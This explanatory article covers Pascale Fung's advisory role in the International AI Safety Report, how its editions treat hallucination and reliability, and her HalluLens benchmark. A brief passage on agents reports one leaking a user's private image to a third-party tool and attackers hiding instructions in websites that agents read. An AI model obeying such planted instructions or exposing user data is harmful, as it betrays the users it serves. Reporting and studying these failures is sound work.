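# Pascale Fung and the International AI Safety Report

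## What was Pascale Fung's role in the International AI Safety Report?

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to reduce them. It grew out of the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, where the countries present agreed to support such a review. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, became its chair. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website, Bengio says the report was modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

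The report has had three editions. The interim report came out in May 2024 for the AI Seoul Summit. The first full report (the 2025 report) followed on 29 January 2025, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. The second full report (the 2026 report) appeared in February 2026. The British government provides part of the secretariat, but it agreed at the start that the scientists should have complete independence, and Bengio thanked it for this in the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). The writers summarise evidence and make no policy recommendations.

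All three editions deal with general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks; chatbots are the familiar example. Such a model hallucinates when it outputs false or made-up content, though Fung's papers define hallucination more narrowly. Reliability is how consistently an AI system does what its users need and expect.

Pascale Fung was a Senior Adviser to the International AI Safety Report, one of the experts Bengio appointed to help the writers. She was not one of the writers, and no government nominated her. She is a chair professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), where she directed the Centre for AI Research from 2018 to 2024. She later became a senior director of AI research at Meta and has since co-founded AMI Labs. She has spent much of her career on systems that converse with people, and her website lists hallucination and toxicity in chatbots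 among her research topics. According to her HKUST biography, she is also interested in the capabilities and limits of frontier models, with the aim of making them easier to control and trust.

### Who decided, who wrote and who advised

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (1 February 2024) sets out the principles and procedures for the interim report and the 2025 report. It gives most of the power to the Chair, who makes the final decisions on the scope, the membership of the Writing Group and the content, including the final wording. The Writing Group drafts the reports, and the Chair also appoints senior expert advisers "to provide direction, advice, and support to the writing group".

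The rules do not define "direction", which is a strong word for the role of Senior Advisers, who cannot decide anything. The UK government did not specify how often they would meet, whether each of them would read the whole draft, or whether the writers had to answer their comments. An adviser who reshaped a chapter would have the same title as one who emailed a few remarks.

The Expert Advisory Panel is a separate body with more precisely defined duties. It advises the Chair, whereas the Senior Advisers help the writers. The Panel had to meet at least twice while each report was being developed, with the Chair presiding, and give feedback on drafts. Each nation at the Bletchley summit nominated a member, as did the European Union and the United Nations. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members* lists the members by country and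 organisation. China's member was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The two groups are easy to confuse, partly because of imprecise publicity. The 2025 report had 96 contributors, including writers and Senior Advisers, but only the Panel's members were nominated. Mila's launch announcement referred to all 96 as experts "nominated by 30 countries, the UN, EU, and OECD". A reader who came across Fung's name through that announcement would reasonably but wrongly assume that she officially represented a country or organization.

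### Her place in the three contributor lists

| Edition | Senior Advisers | Entry for Fung | Change from the edition before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 26 | HKUST, with a note that she contributed before taking up her role at Meta | – |
| 2025 report, January 2025 | 32 | The same note, without HKUST | Seven people joined and one left |
| 2026 report, February 2026 | 24 | None | One person joined and nine left |

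Her disappearance from the 2026 list invites a story about a falling-out, or about Meta. The list gives little support to either. Eight other Senior Advisers from 2025 went at the same time: Olubayo Adekanmbi, David Dalrymple, Edward Felten, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, Andreas Krause, Percy Liang, Alice Oh and Dawn Song. They came from universities, a British research agency and the International Monetary Fund, among other places, and most had no note of any kind beside their names. The only newcomer was Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University. (The author list in the online catalogue APO still includes Felten for 2026, but not Fung.)

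Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also describe the advisers' job differently. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the Panel, the Senior Advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society review a consolidated draft. The writers then take up the feedback "where appropriate". Senior Advisers may well have had a similar reviewing role in 2024, but this description is weak evidence about Fung's own work because it covers an edition in which she had no listed part.

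### The note about Meta

According to the note in the interim report, Fung "contributed as a Senior Adviser prior to taking up her role at Meta". Her appointment was therefore known by May 2024, when the interim report came out, but it is unclear whether she had already started. Neither HKUST's biography nor Fung's website gives a date for the move, though her directorship at HKUST ended in 2024, which is consistent with a move around that time.

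This narrows down when she can have done the work. The project began after the November 2023 summit, and Bengio said the interim report took six months. If she joined Meta in about May 2024, her advice falls almost entirely within that period. The 2025 report builds on the interim report and repeats the note about her, but its writers worked until 5 December 2024. Judging by these dates, her second credit probably reflects advice she gave on the first edition, so she may not have seen the material new to the 2025 report. One addition that Bengio (2025) singled out in *International AI Safety Report* was a discussion of open-weight models, which developers release for others to download and run. Meta was a leading producer of such models with its Llama series.

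Fung's credit line probably carries a note to show that she gave her advice as an academic, before she had an employer with a stake in the findings. In his closing note to the interim report, Bengio, the Chair, wrote that the team had limited input to the writers, the Senior Advisers and some outside experts, and had excluded private-sector representatives "to avoid conflicts of interest". Having a Senior Adviser employed by Meta would have seemed inconsistent with that rule. This is an inference, since no known document connects the rule to her entry or explains who decided that her work should end.

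Some details support this reading. Vidushi Marda, another Senior Adviser, moved between organisations after the interim report and appears in the 2025 report under the new affiliation with no note, so a change of job did not by itself lead to one. Fung kept her chair at HKUST while at Meta, according to a speaker's biography from FCCIHK, the French chamber of commerce in Hong Kong. The 2025 list could therefore have given HKUST as her affiliation, as the interim list did, but it has only the Meta note.

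The private-sector rule cannot explain every case, because Paul Christiano has the same kind of note in the interim report and he was leaving for the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. The UK government's principles also call for openness about contributors' interests, and a note like Fung's would serve that purpose even without a ban on company input. The exclusion had limits too, since Japan's nominee to the Panel, Hiroaki Kitano, came from Sony. Fung's current job at an AI company seems to have mattered, rather than any past work for one. HKUST's biography lists her as a consultant on responsible AI at Meta in 2022 and a visiting researcher at Google in 2023, both before she advised on the report.

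Companies became involved soon afterwards. In the same closing note, Bengio invited them to submit evidence for the next edition, and in the 2025 report he thanked Meta among the industry reviewers, along with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Meta also reviewed the 2026 report. There is no sign that Fung took part in either review. According to the conference Rise of AI, she led research at Meta on AI agents and "world modeling", which is quite different from commenting on policy documents for the company. Her credit as a Senior Adviser is separate from Meta's credit as a reviewer, and neither is evidence for the other.

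Neither Fung, HKUST nor Meta is known to have published an account of her advice. Some institutions did publicize their part. For example, *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025) describes the involvement of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Fung's HKUST page mentions her work with the World Economic Forum, the Partnership on AI and a United Nations expert network, but neither that page nor her own website mentions the report. She may have thought it a minor commitment, or the pages may just not have been updated.

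### A colleague among the writers

Leila Khalatbari, who also came from HKUST, was in the Writing Group for the interim report and the 2025 report, but is not among the writers in 2026. She and Fung had already worked together on *Learn What NOT to Learn* (Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues, 2023), which presented a way to make chatbots less toxic. Fung was the last of its seven authors.

Their method starts with two helper models, one trained on safe conversations and one on toxic ones. For every training example, each helper produces its own probabilities for the next word. The researchers then train the main chatbot to minimise a quantity with three parts:

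ξ · (prediction error) − γ · D(chatbot, toxic model) + λ · D(chatbot, safe model)

The prediction error is the ordinary training signal and keeps the sentences sensible. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The minus sign rewards the chatbot for moving away from the toxic model, and the last term rewards it for moving towards the safe one. The weights ξ, γ and λ set how much coherence the chatbot gives up for safety. Khalatbari and colleagues reported up to a fourfold cut in toxicity, with fluency and engagingness four to six times higher than in the systems they compared it with. The helper models are needed only in training, so the finished chatbot runs no slower.

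In a passage on bias, the interim report describes a similar method, training a model on both biased and unbiased samples "so that the model learns what to do and what not to do". The similarity is weak evidence of a connection, because the report calls the method conventional, and Khalatbari and colleagues cite earlier work that learned from good and bad examples. The contributor list also doesn't show who wrote which passage. The Chair appointed both women, and nothing public shows that Fung recommended Khalatbari or advised her on a draft. The evidence shows only that they were co-authors who then worked on the same large project.

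### What can be attributed to her

Under the UK government's rules, writers and Senior Advisers "assume shared credit as contributors to the Report". Librarians have taken this literally, and the Social Science Research Council's entry for Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* lists Fung as an author alongside the people who wrote the text. Someone relying on that entry could attribute any sentence of the 2025 report to her.

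The report's contents cannot be read as Fung's own views, because both the interim report and the 2025 report state that they do not represent the views of "any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups". This disclaimer covers even the Chair, who had the final decision on every word. Bengio and colleagues softened it to "does not necessarily represent" in the 2026 report, but by then Fung was no longer on the list. The nearest thing to a statement in her name is a passage in the 2025 report where the contributors write as "we". They consider the report essential and say they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but they do not record who disagreed about what.

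The interim report cites a 2023 survey of hallucination that Fung co-wrote. The citation shows that the writers used her work, but they could have done so without speaking to her.

Given the procedure for disputes, an adviser's silence doesn't necessarily mean agreement. Bengio and the secretariat had to seek consensus only among the Panel's members. If they failed, Bengio decided. Panel members then saw a near-final version and could have any remaining objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules don't offer Senior Advisers this option.

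The interim report's section on differing views includes objections from only one person, Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the Panel. He thought the general tone was "excessively negative". As Bengio summarised the complaint, the language could make readers think humanity's outlook is bleak whatever anyone does, and policymakers might then take the report less seriously. Seoighe also wanted later editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education and democratic processes, and he called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. If Fung had also objected to the tone, she could have told the writers or Bengio, but she had no right to have her objection printed, so the absence of a dissent under her name is not evidence that she agreed with the text.

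## What do the reports say about hallucination and reliability?

All three editions present hallucination as a problem that developers can reduce but have not solved, and the wording gets firmer over time. The interim report says only that hallucination "is a challenge, but it can be reduced". The 2025 report adds that there are "no fail-proof methods" against it. The 2026 report says that models hallucinate less often, but that no combination of methods gives the reliability that critical uses require.

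The reports organize the subject differently. The interim report has a short paragraph on hallucination in a chapter about technical remedies, and a separate section on products that don't work as people expect. The 2025 report combines the two as "reliability issues". The 2026 report extends the discussion to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision.

### Three remedies for hallucination

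Language models commonly invent citations, biographies and facts. The interim report defines hallucination loosely, as "falsehoods and made-up content". This covers a wrong date as well as an imaginary book, and it doesn't separate errors in summarising a document from errors in answering from memory, a distinction that matters in Fung's papers.

Bengio and his team list three remedies, with about a sentence on each, but don't explain where they fail. Other passages in the reports help explain this, and some weaknesses follow from how each remedy works.

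One remedy is to fine-tune the model to be truthful. After a model has learned from a vast body of text, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples or ratings. They reward it for answering correctly and for judging its own competence accurately, so that it admits when it doesn't know. But someone has to decide which answers are correct, and human raters can only reward what looks right to them. The interim report cites research in which several widely used chatbots sometimes matched their stated views to the user's, regardless of the truth. The 2025 report cites stronger evidence. In one experiment, researchers trained a system on feedback from people who had little time to judge its summaries. The summaries became more convincing but less true, and they often contained fake quotations that the raters took for real. Fine-tuning on hurried feedback can therefore make hallucinations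 harder to catch.

Another remedy is to give the model a database. The system searches it for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer using both these passages and what it learned in training. Developers can update the database without retraining the model, so the model can answer questions about events after its training ended. But Bengio and his team note that models still do worse on tests that need new information. The search may also return an irrelevant passage, the database may be out of date, or the model may misread a good source. In a legal brief, for example, the search could return a real case and the model could still misstate the court's decision.

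Detection leaves the model as it is and warns the user when an answer looks untrustworthy. The interim report cites a method that Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar published in 2023. The system asks the model the same question several times and groups together the answers that mean the same thing, even if the wording differs. It then calculates the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

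H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of each meaning c. If the model names the same city every time, H is 0. If its answers split evenly between five cities, H is ln 5, or about 1.6, and the system can flag the answer as a guess. But H is also 0 if the model gives the same wrong city every time, so the method misses consistent errors. It also takes more computation, because the model has to answer several times, and it doesn't help users who ignore warnings.

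### When products fail

The interim report's section on unreliable products covers the gap between what people believe a system can do and what it can actually do, but doesn't use the word "hallucination". Bengio and his team took their list of failures from *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, a 2022 paper by Deborah Raji and three colleagues. Raji was in the interim report's Writing Group, which is enough to explain the choice of that list without involving the Senior Advisers.

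| Group | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | People use the system for something it cannot do, in principle or in practice |
| Engineering failures | Developers design or build the system badly, or leave out safety features |
| Post-deployment failures | The system breaks down under real conditions, under deliberate attack or through unexpected interactions |
| Communication failures | The seller invents, exaggerates or misrepresents what the system can do |

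The groups overlap. A company that mismeasures what its model can do may advertise it for an impossible task, and customers then discover the limits after release. What is impossible also changes over time. Language models once could not take account of events after their training, but retrieval has partly fixed that. Other tasks need data that no model can get, because nobody has put it in a computable form or because the law bars access to it.

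General-purpose AI is harder to test than a narrow tool, such as a program that reads X-rays, because the maker of a chatbot can't list everything that people will ask of it. The writers think that developers could still make substantial progress in restricting unsuitable uses. Testing can also miss problems that turn up later. Researchers had thoroughly evaluated AI-written code, for instance, yet experience with real projects suggested that it could introduce serious bugs that programmers overlooked.

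### The bar exam

The fullest example is about law. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for a licence to practise law in the United States, "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". It also put the model in the 88th percentile on the LSAT, the entrance test for law schools. According to Bengio, Eric Martínez re-evaluated the bar exam result and found substantially lower percentiles under different test conditions, or when GPT-4 was compared with people who had passed on their first attempt.

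The model's percentile on an exam depends on who else took it, even if the model's answers stay the same. Suppose 1,000 people sit the exam, of whom 600 have failed it before and 400 are newcomers. A score higher than those of 580 repeaters and 320 newcomers is at the 90th percentile overall, but only at the 80th among newcomers. If 100 of the newcomers failed, the same score is at about the 73rd percentile among the newcomers who passed.

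According to Bengio, some lawyers adopted the technology because they trusted the exam result. They faced severe professional consequences for the model's errors, which included inaccurate citations and inappropriate format and phrasing. The exam had not tested whether the model could find real precedents and cite them correctly. Under the classification, the headline score was a communication failure and the false citations were an engineering failure.

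The argument is weak on one point, because neither the interim report nor the 2025 report names a lawyer who chose GPT-4 because of its exam result, and lawyers could have started using chatbots for many other reasons. Both editions also leave out the re-evaluated percentiles, so a reader can't tell how far the score fell. Even without these details, the case supports the broader point that benchmarks have limits. Bengio and the writers make this point in the 2025 report's chapter on risk management, noting that a language model can pass the bar exam without being able to write an effective legal brief.

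### What the 2025 report added

The 2025 report makes hallucination one type of reliability issue, alongside failures of common sense, such as getting basic calculations wrong, and failures of contextual knowledge, such as giving outdated information about events. Bengio and the writers give two examples of hallucination: a legal brief that cites a non-existent precedent, and a reduced fare for bereaved passengers under a policy that didn't exist. Fung had probably finished advising before the writers reorganised the subject this way.

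The definition of hallucination also gets looser. The reliability section uses the term for any "inaccurate or misleading information" that an AI system generates, while the risk management chapter keeps the interim report's wording. Outdated information and wrong medical information seem to fit the looser definition, but the table lists them outside the hallucination row. A year later, Bengio and colleagues moved both into that row. A claim that hallucinations have become less common can therefore mean different things, depending on which errors count.

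The passage on remedies repeats the earlier one almost word for word but adds two techniques. Software can check each claim in an answer separately, so that one false sentence isn't missed among nine true ones, and a system can estimate the model's confidence as a number. In the more pessimistic section on reliability, Bengio and the writers find "no robust evidence on the efficacy" of recently proposed methods against hallucination. That makes it unclear how they know that hallucination can be reduced. Perhaps they mean that the methods work in experiments and that nobody has shown how well they work in ordinary use, but they don't say so.

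The reports give very few figures. The section on reliability gives no hallucination rate for any model, and its only score is GPT-4's bar exam result. The most specific evidence is a 2022 study in which programmers who used AI wrote code with more security vulnerabilities and were unaware of it. The writers acknowledge that models had improved substantially since then.

The International AI Safety Report says the main gap is that nobody knows how well existing safeguards work. Some problems appear only in real use, so tests before release miss them, and reproducible tests are hard to design. Without standard requirements for testing and documenting a model, governments cannot easily verify what its developer claims about it. Companies have little incentive to follow the good practices that exist, and too few qualified people and institutions can check whether they do. Governments also want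 to discourage exaggerated claims and over-reliance without holding back innovation, and their success depends partly on how well the public understands AI.

### How agents change the problem

In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues argue that failures by agents can cause more harm than failures by chatbots, because people have fewer chances to step in. A chatbot that invents a refund policy can do little harm until someone believes it, but an agent can pay out the refund itself.

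Agents also fail in new ways. One exposed a user's private image by sending it to a third-party tool. Others lose track of information they need later in a task. Agents working together can pass errors to one another. Bengio and colleagues describe a system for reviewing research literature in which a lead agent divides the question among several subagents. If one reports a false finding, the lead agent may build the review on it. Asking a second agent to check may not help much if both run on the same model, since they may make the same mistake. Attackers can also cause failures by hiding instructions in a website that the agent reads.

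Agents fail more often on longer tasks because each step is another chance to make an error. If any error ruins the task and errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it finishes a 20-step task about 82% of the time and a 100-step task about 37% of the time. Agents that correct their mistakes will do better, but the 2026 report lists recovering from basic errors in long workflows as something AI systems struggled with at the time.

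Of the older remedies, retrieval and fine-tuning can still improve the model inside an agent, but warning the user does little good if the agent acts before anyone reads the warning. Bengio and colleagues therefore put more weight on measures outside the model. Developers can test an agent in a closed environment before releasing it and monitor its interactions with tools and other agents.

There is better evidence about the reliability of models than of agents. By early 2026, hallucinations had generally become less likely, though leading models still gave confident wrong answers to short factual questions at significant rates. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions, though patients may not act on all of them. For agents, Bengio and colleagues had a survey of 67 deployed systems that covers their release dates and uses but not how often they fail.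 Systematic tests of agents' reliability were scarce and had no common standard. Evidence of agents causing one another to fail in real use was also limited, so the warnings about groups of agents rest largely on reasoning about how such systems work. Policymakers face a new question about who is liable when an agent causes harm, which is especially hard to answer if nobody can tell which of several agents went wrong.

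### Hallucination in late 2026

More recent tests distinguish between knowing an answer and declining to answer when the model doesn't know, which the reports tend to treat together. *All evaluations*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, includes AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall and hallucination. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate, answering 68% of questions correctly. The test's overall index adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the index with 54 out of a possible 100, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on 48 and Fable 5.1 on 46.

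Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and had an index of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon got no more right than Fable 5.1, so it was wrong on at most about 14%. It more often declined or gave a partial answer instead of a wrong one.

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested this second ability by asking 21 models of various types and sizes about more than 60,000 fictitious terms and entities derived from real ones. Average hallucination rates reached 86.7% in some cases. Even frontier models failed to abstain, especially when the question was worded as if the thing existed.

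The 86.7% figure comes from the worst results on a test made up entirely of trick questions about fictitious terms, so it does not measure how often people encounter hallucinations in everyday use. The test is still relevant to everyday use because Jung and Gonen found that the fictitious terms can stand in for rare real ones, on which models are also more prone to hallucinate. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents on an obscure point is unintentionally asking a similar question, since the request assumes that such a case exists.

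## What does Fung's own research say about hallucination?

Fung's papers define hallucination by comparing a model's output with the material available to the model, while the International AI Safety Report compares the output with the truth. The two definitions usually cover the same errors, but the one in Fung's 2025 paper can exclude some false answers and include some true ones.

Fung's three main papers on hallucination appeared in 2022, 2023 and 2025. She is the last listed author of each, a position usually given to the senior researcher. The papers don't show which ideas were hers, but they are better evidence of her views than the International AI Safety Report, because co-authors normally endorse the whole paper.

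### Departing from the source

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on summarisation, dialogue, question answering, translation and other tasks. All eleven authors worked at Fung's HKUST centre. The survey predates ChatGPT, and many of the systems it covers turned one text into another. It uses a standard definition of hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and divides hallucinations into two types.

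An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In their example, an article gives 2019 as the year when the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine, and the model's summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor refutes. The same article mentions clinical trials of a Covid-19 vaccine without saying where, and the summary says that China has started trials.

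Extrinsic hallucinations can therefore be true, and even useful as background. Ji and colleagues report that most researchers were still wary of them because a reader can't check them against the source. Researchers tolerated them least in summaries and text generated from tables of data, and more in open-ended chat, where the system also has to keep the user interested.

The survey uses "faithfulness" for agreement with the source and "factuality" for agreement with the world. If a model recites someone's real email address from its training data, Ji and colleagues count that as a hallucination because the address was not in the input, even though it is accurate and therefore a privacy problem.

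Their scheme worked less well for question answering, where there may be no source text. They found no standard definition of hallucination for that task. Researchers mostly treated world knowledge as the source, which makes faithfulness and factuality the same thing. Answering questions without a source text was a marginal case in early 2022 but soon became normal with chatbots.

### ChatGPT in early 2023

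About ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Fung's group published an early systematic test of it, *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity* (Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2023). The group used 23 public data sets covering eight kinds of language task. ChatGPT did better on most tasks than other language models that were also given no worked examples, and on some it beat models fine-tuned for them.

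Bang and colleagues found that ChatGPT hallucinated like other language models. It produced more extrinsic hallucinations, drawn from what it had retained from training, because it had no outside database to consult. The evaluation's most prominent figure, an average accuracy of 63.41%, measures reasoning across ten categories, not hallucination. They called ChatGPT "an unreliable reasoner" and found it better at deduction than induction.

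Follow-up instructions from the user helped a little, raising summarisation scores by 8% on ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a reference summary, and translation scores by 2% on a similar measure. All these results describe the chatbot of early 2023. The researchers blamed its extrinsic hallucinations on its lack of access to external sources, a limitation that chatbots with web search no longer have.

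### When a wrong answer is not a hallucination

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adapts the old taxonomy to models that answer from memory and presents a benchmark (a set of standard tests). Fung worked on HalluLens at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, where the two lead authors were interns.

The "source" now includes the model's training data as well as the user's input. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, while an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the training data and the input can neither support nor refute it. Factuality is separate, and depends on whether an outside authority would call the answer correct.

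The new wording changes how some of the survey's own examples are classified. The sentence about Chinese vaccine trials was extrinsic in 2022 but now seems to be intrinsic, because that category now covers statements that the input doesn't support. The recited email address no longer seems to be a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data.

Bang and colleagues illustrate the distinction with the Summer Olympics. In December 2024, a user asks a model when the latest Games took place. The model, whose training data end in September 2023, answers Tokyo, 2021. The answer is wrong, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but it isn't a hallucination, because it matches the training data. An answer of Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, would be a hallucination. In another example, the user supplies a document that puts the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took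 place according to the document. Answering "Paris" would be a hallucination even though the Games were held there, because it contradicts the document.

Bang and colleagues want to separate hallucination from factuality because the standard for factuality lies outside the model, changes over time and is sometimes contested. The standard for hallucination is fixed once the model has its training data and its input. They apply this standard strictly, so a controversial claim doesn't count as a hallucination if anything in the training data supports it, and neither does a popular myth that the model learned from the web.

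For this reason they classify TruthfulQA, a well-known test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, as a test of factuality. They also ran Llama-3.1-405B on the test and found that more than 200 of the answers marked wrong, about a quarter of the test set, could have been correct. One item in the answer key states that recreational cannabis is illegal everywhere in Asia, but Thailand decriminalised the drug for a time after the test came out.

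The definition is weak because outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. Even if they could, data that large probably contains some support for almost any common falsehood, so many bad answers would not count as hallucinations under a strict reading.

### What HalluLens asks models to do

Bang and colleagues got round this by assuming that every leading model has been trained on Wikipedia. They wrote three new tests of extrinsic hallucination and tried them on 13 models. A language model generates fresh questions for each run, so developers can't train their models on the answers.

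PreciseWikiQA consists of 5,000 short factual questions, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. The questions come equally from ten levels of difficulty, based on how central each page is within Wikipedia. The model should know the answers, so declining to answer counts as a false refusal. If r is the share of questions it refuses and h is the share of its attempted answers that are wrong, then:

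share of all questions answered correctly = (1 − r)(1 − h)

For GPT-4o, r is 4.13% and h is 45.15%, which gives about 53%.

LongWiki has 250 prompts that require answers of at least a paragraph, such as a request to describe the effects of a particular cyclone on the island of Réunion. Software splits each answer into claims and looks for support for them in Wikipedia. Precision is the share of claims that have support. A model could get high precision by writing one safe sentence, so the researchers also measure how close each answer comes to 32 supported claims.

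NonExistentRefusal, like the more recent PhantomBench, tests models with prompts about things that don't exist. For 8,000 of the prompts, the researchers made up names by mixing those of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. For another 1,950, language models invented businesses, events and products, including a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. The model being tested should say that it doesn't know of any such thing. The false acceptance rate is how often it writes as though the thing were real.

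| Model | Refused real questions | Wrong when it answered | Right overall | LongWiki precision | Accepted invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 48% | 9% | 45% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52% | 37% | 30% | 54% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57% | 27% | 32% | 57% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20% | 50% | 40% | 52% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 8% | 81% | 17% | 39% | 86% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% | 76% | 24% | 38% | 83% |
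| Gemma-2-9B | 23% | 76% | 19% | 49% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 19% | 68% | 26% | 52% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 85% | 13% | 45% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16% | 78% | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64% | 51% | 18% | 65% | 40% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 56% | 19% | 57% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 53% | 71% | 42% |

No model is best on every measure. Out of 100 short questions, GPT-4o gets about 53 right and 43 wrong, and refuses four. Llama-3.1-405B gets 32 right and 12 wrong, and refuses 57. GPT-4o looks better to someone who wants answers. But if a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds, as in the AA-Omniscience index, Llama-3.1-405B scores about 20 to GPT-4o's 9.

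The refusal rates for invented things also need to be read alongside those for real ones. Llama-3.1-8B seems good at spotting invented things, but it refused 83% of the questions about real ones, so it may just refuse a lot. The Gemma models refused every question about an invented medicine because they wouldn't discuss medicines at all.

The researchers at Meta had an obvious conflict of interest, since they were testing Meta's Llama models and using Llama models as the judges. Llama-3.1-405B even checked the claims in its own LongWiki answers. When the researchers compared the judges with people, the judge for short questions was about 96% accurate, both at recognising refusals and at marking answers. Bang and colleagues reported in the conference version of the paper that the automatic verdicts on LongWiki matched human ones only 76.8% of the time. Small gaps between models on that test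 therefore mean little. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest on LongWiki by a wide margin, which is some evidence against favouritism.

For intrinsic hallucination, Bang and colleagues recommend three existing tests. On one of them, which uses news summaries, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 1.5% in December 2024. On PreciseWikiQA, it was wrong in 45% of the answers it attempted. The tests differ in difficulty as well as type, but a single "hallucination rate" for GPT-4o would be of little use to a buyer. On FaithEval, another of the recommended tests, models did much worse when a passage contradicted common knowledge. They often answered from what they had learned in training instead of from the passage.

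The models in the table are several generations old, and the benchmark covers only English. HalluLens appears to be Fung's most recent major paper on hallucination. Researchers still cite the older survey, for example in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026).

### How the definitions differ in practice

The interim report's definition, "falsehoods and made-up content", does not mention a source. Applying each definition as worded gives these results:

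| Answer | Interim report | HalluLens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Games (outdated) | Hallucination | Factual error only |
| Cape Town hosted the latest Summer Games (invented) | Hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination |
| Paris, when the user's document says Mars | Unclear: true of the Games, false about the document | Intrinsic hallucination |
| A myth that the model learned from the web | Hallucination | Factual error only |

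Outdated answers have the largest effect on measurement. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about current facts, getting 81 right, giving outdated answers to ten and making up the other nine. Its hallucination rate is 19% on the broad definition and 9% on the narrow one. If someone asks the same questions a year later and ten more of its answers have gone out of date, the broad rate rises to 29% while the narrow rate stays at 9%, although the model hasn't changed.

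The remedies differ too. Teaching a model to admit uncertainty can stop it from inventing a bookstore, but is unlikely to help when all its training data support a wrong answer. Checking whether repeated answers disagree would probably fail as well, because the model would answer "Tokyo" every time.

Giving an outdated model new information can introduce new errors. Bang and colleagues cite research by Zorik Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning a model on new facts made it more likely to hallucinate. If a search tool instead supplies an article about the Paris Games and the model misstates its contents, an intrinsic hallucination replaces the factual error.

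The narrow definition is more useful to developers, who have to find out what went wrong. The distinction doesn't matter to a user who acts on a false answer, so the broad definition suits a report for policymakers, as long as they know what a given rate includes. If a regulator limited hallucinations without defining them, a company could exclude outdated answers and report a lower rate.

By listing outdated information separately from hallucination, the 2025 report comes closer to HalluLens on this point than the other editions do.

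### What the reports cite

In the interim report, Bengio and his team cite the 2022 survey under its 2023 journal date. It is the first of five references for the statement that language models commonly invent citations, biographies and facts, and the only one Fung co-wrote. The report numbers its references in order of first use. The survey is number 46, while others in the same passage are above 700, so the writers evidently also cited it in an earlier chapter.

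The survey fits that statement loosely, since Ji and colleagues wrote mainly about tasks with a source text, and a chatbot that invents a biography is usually working without one. HalluLens would have been a closer match, but it came out in April 2025, after both editions that credit Fung.

The interim report's definition of hallucination does not come from Fung's survey. Its wording is closer to that of another of the five references, *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023), which starts from the definition used by Ji and colleagues but widens it to include conflicts with real-world facts. In HalluLens, Fung and her co-authors criticise Huang et al. for confusing hallucination with factual error, and the same objection applies to the interim report.

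## How do Fung's views on wider AI risks compare with the report's?

Fung's public statements mostly agree with the International AI Safety Report about misuse, unreliable products and hasty releases. They differ most on loss of control. In 2022 Fung said keeping control of AI was mainly a matter of good governance, while the report treats it as an unsolved technical question for future systems. She has made no known public statement on AI and human extinction.

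Fung made her 2022 and 2023 statements before work on the report began, and her 2026 statements well after she had stopped advising. Her opinions may have changed in between, and agreement between her views and the report doesn't show that she influenced the text.

### The three groups of risk

All three editions sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers deliberate harm, such as AI-assisted hacking. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Malfunctions are unintended failures, such as a chatbot giving false medical advice. Systemic risks come from widespread use of AI across society and the economy. For example, there are signs that employers want fewer early-career workers in some occupations, such as writing.

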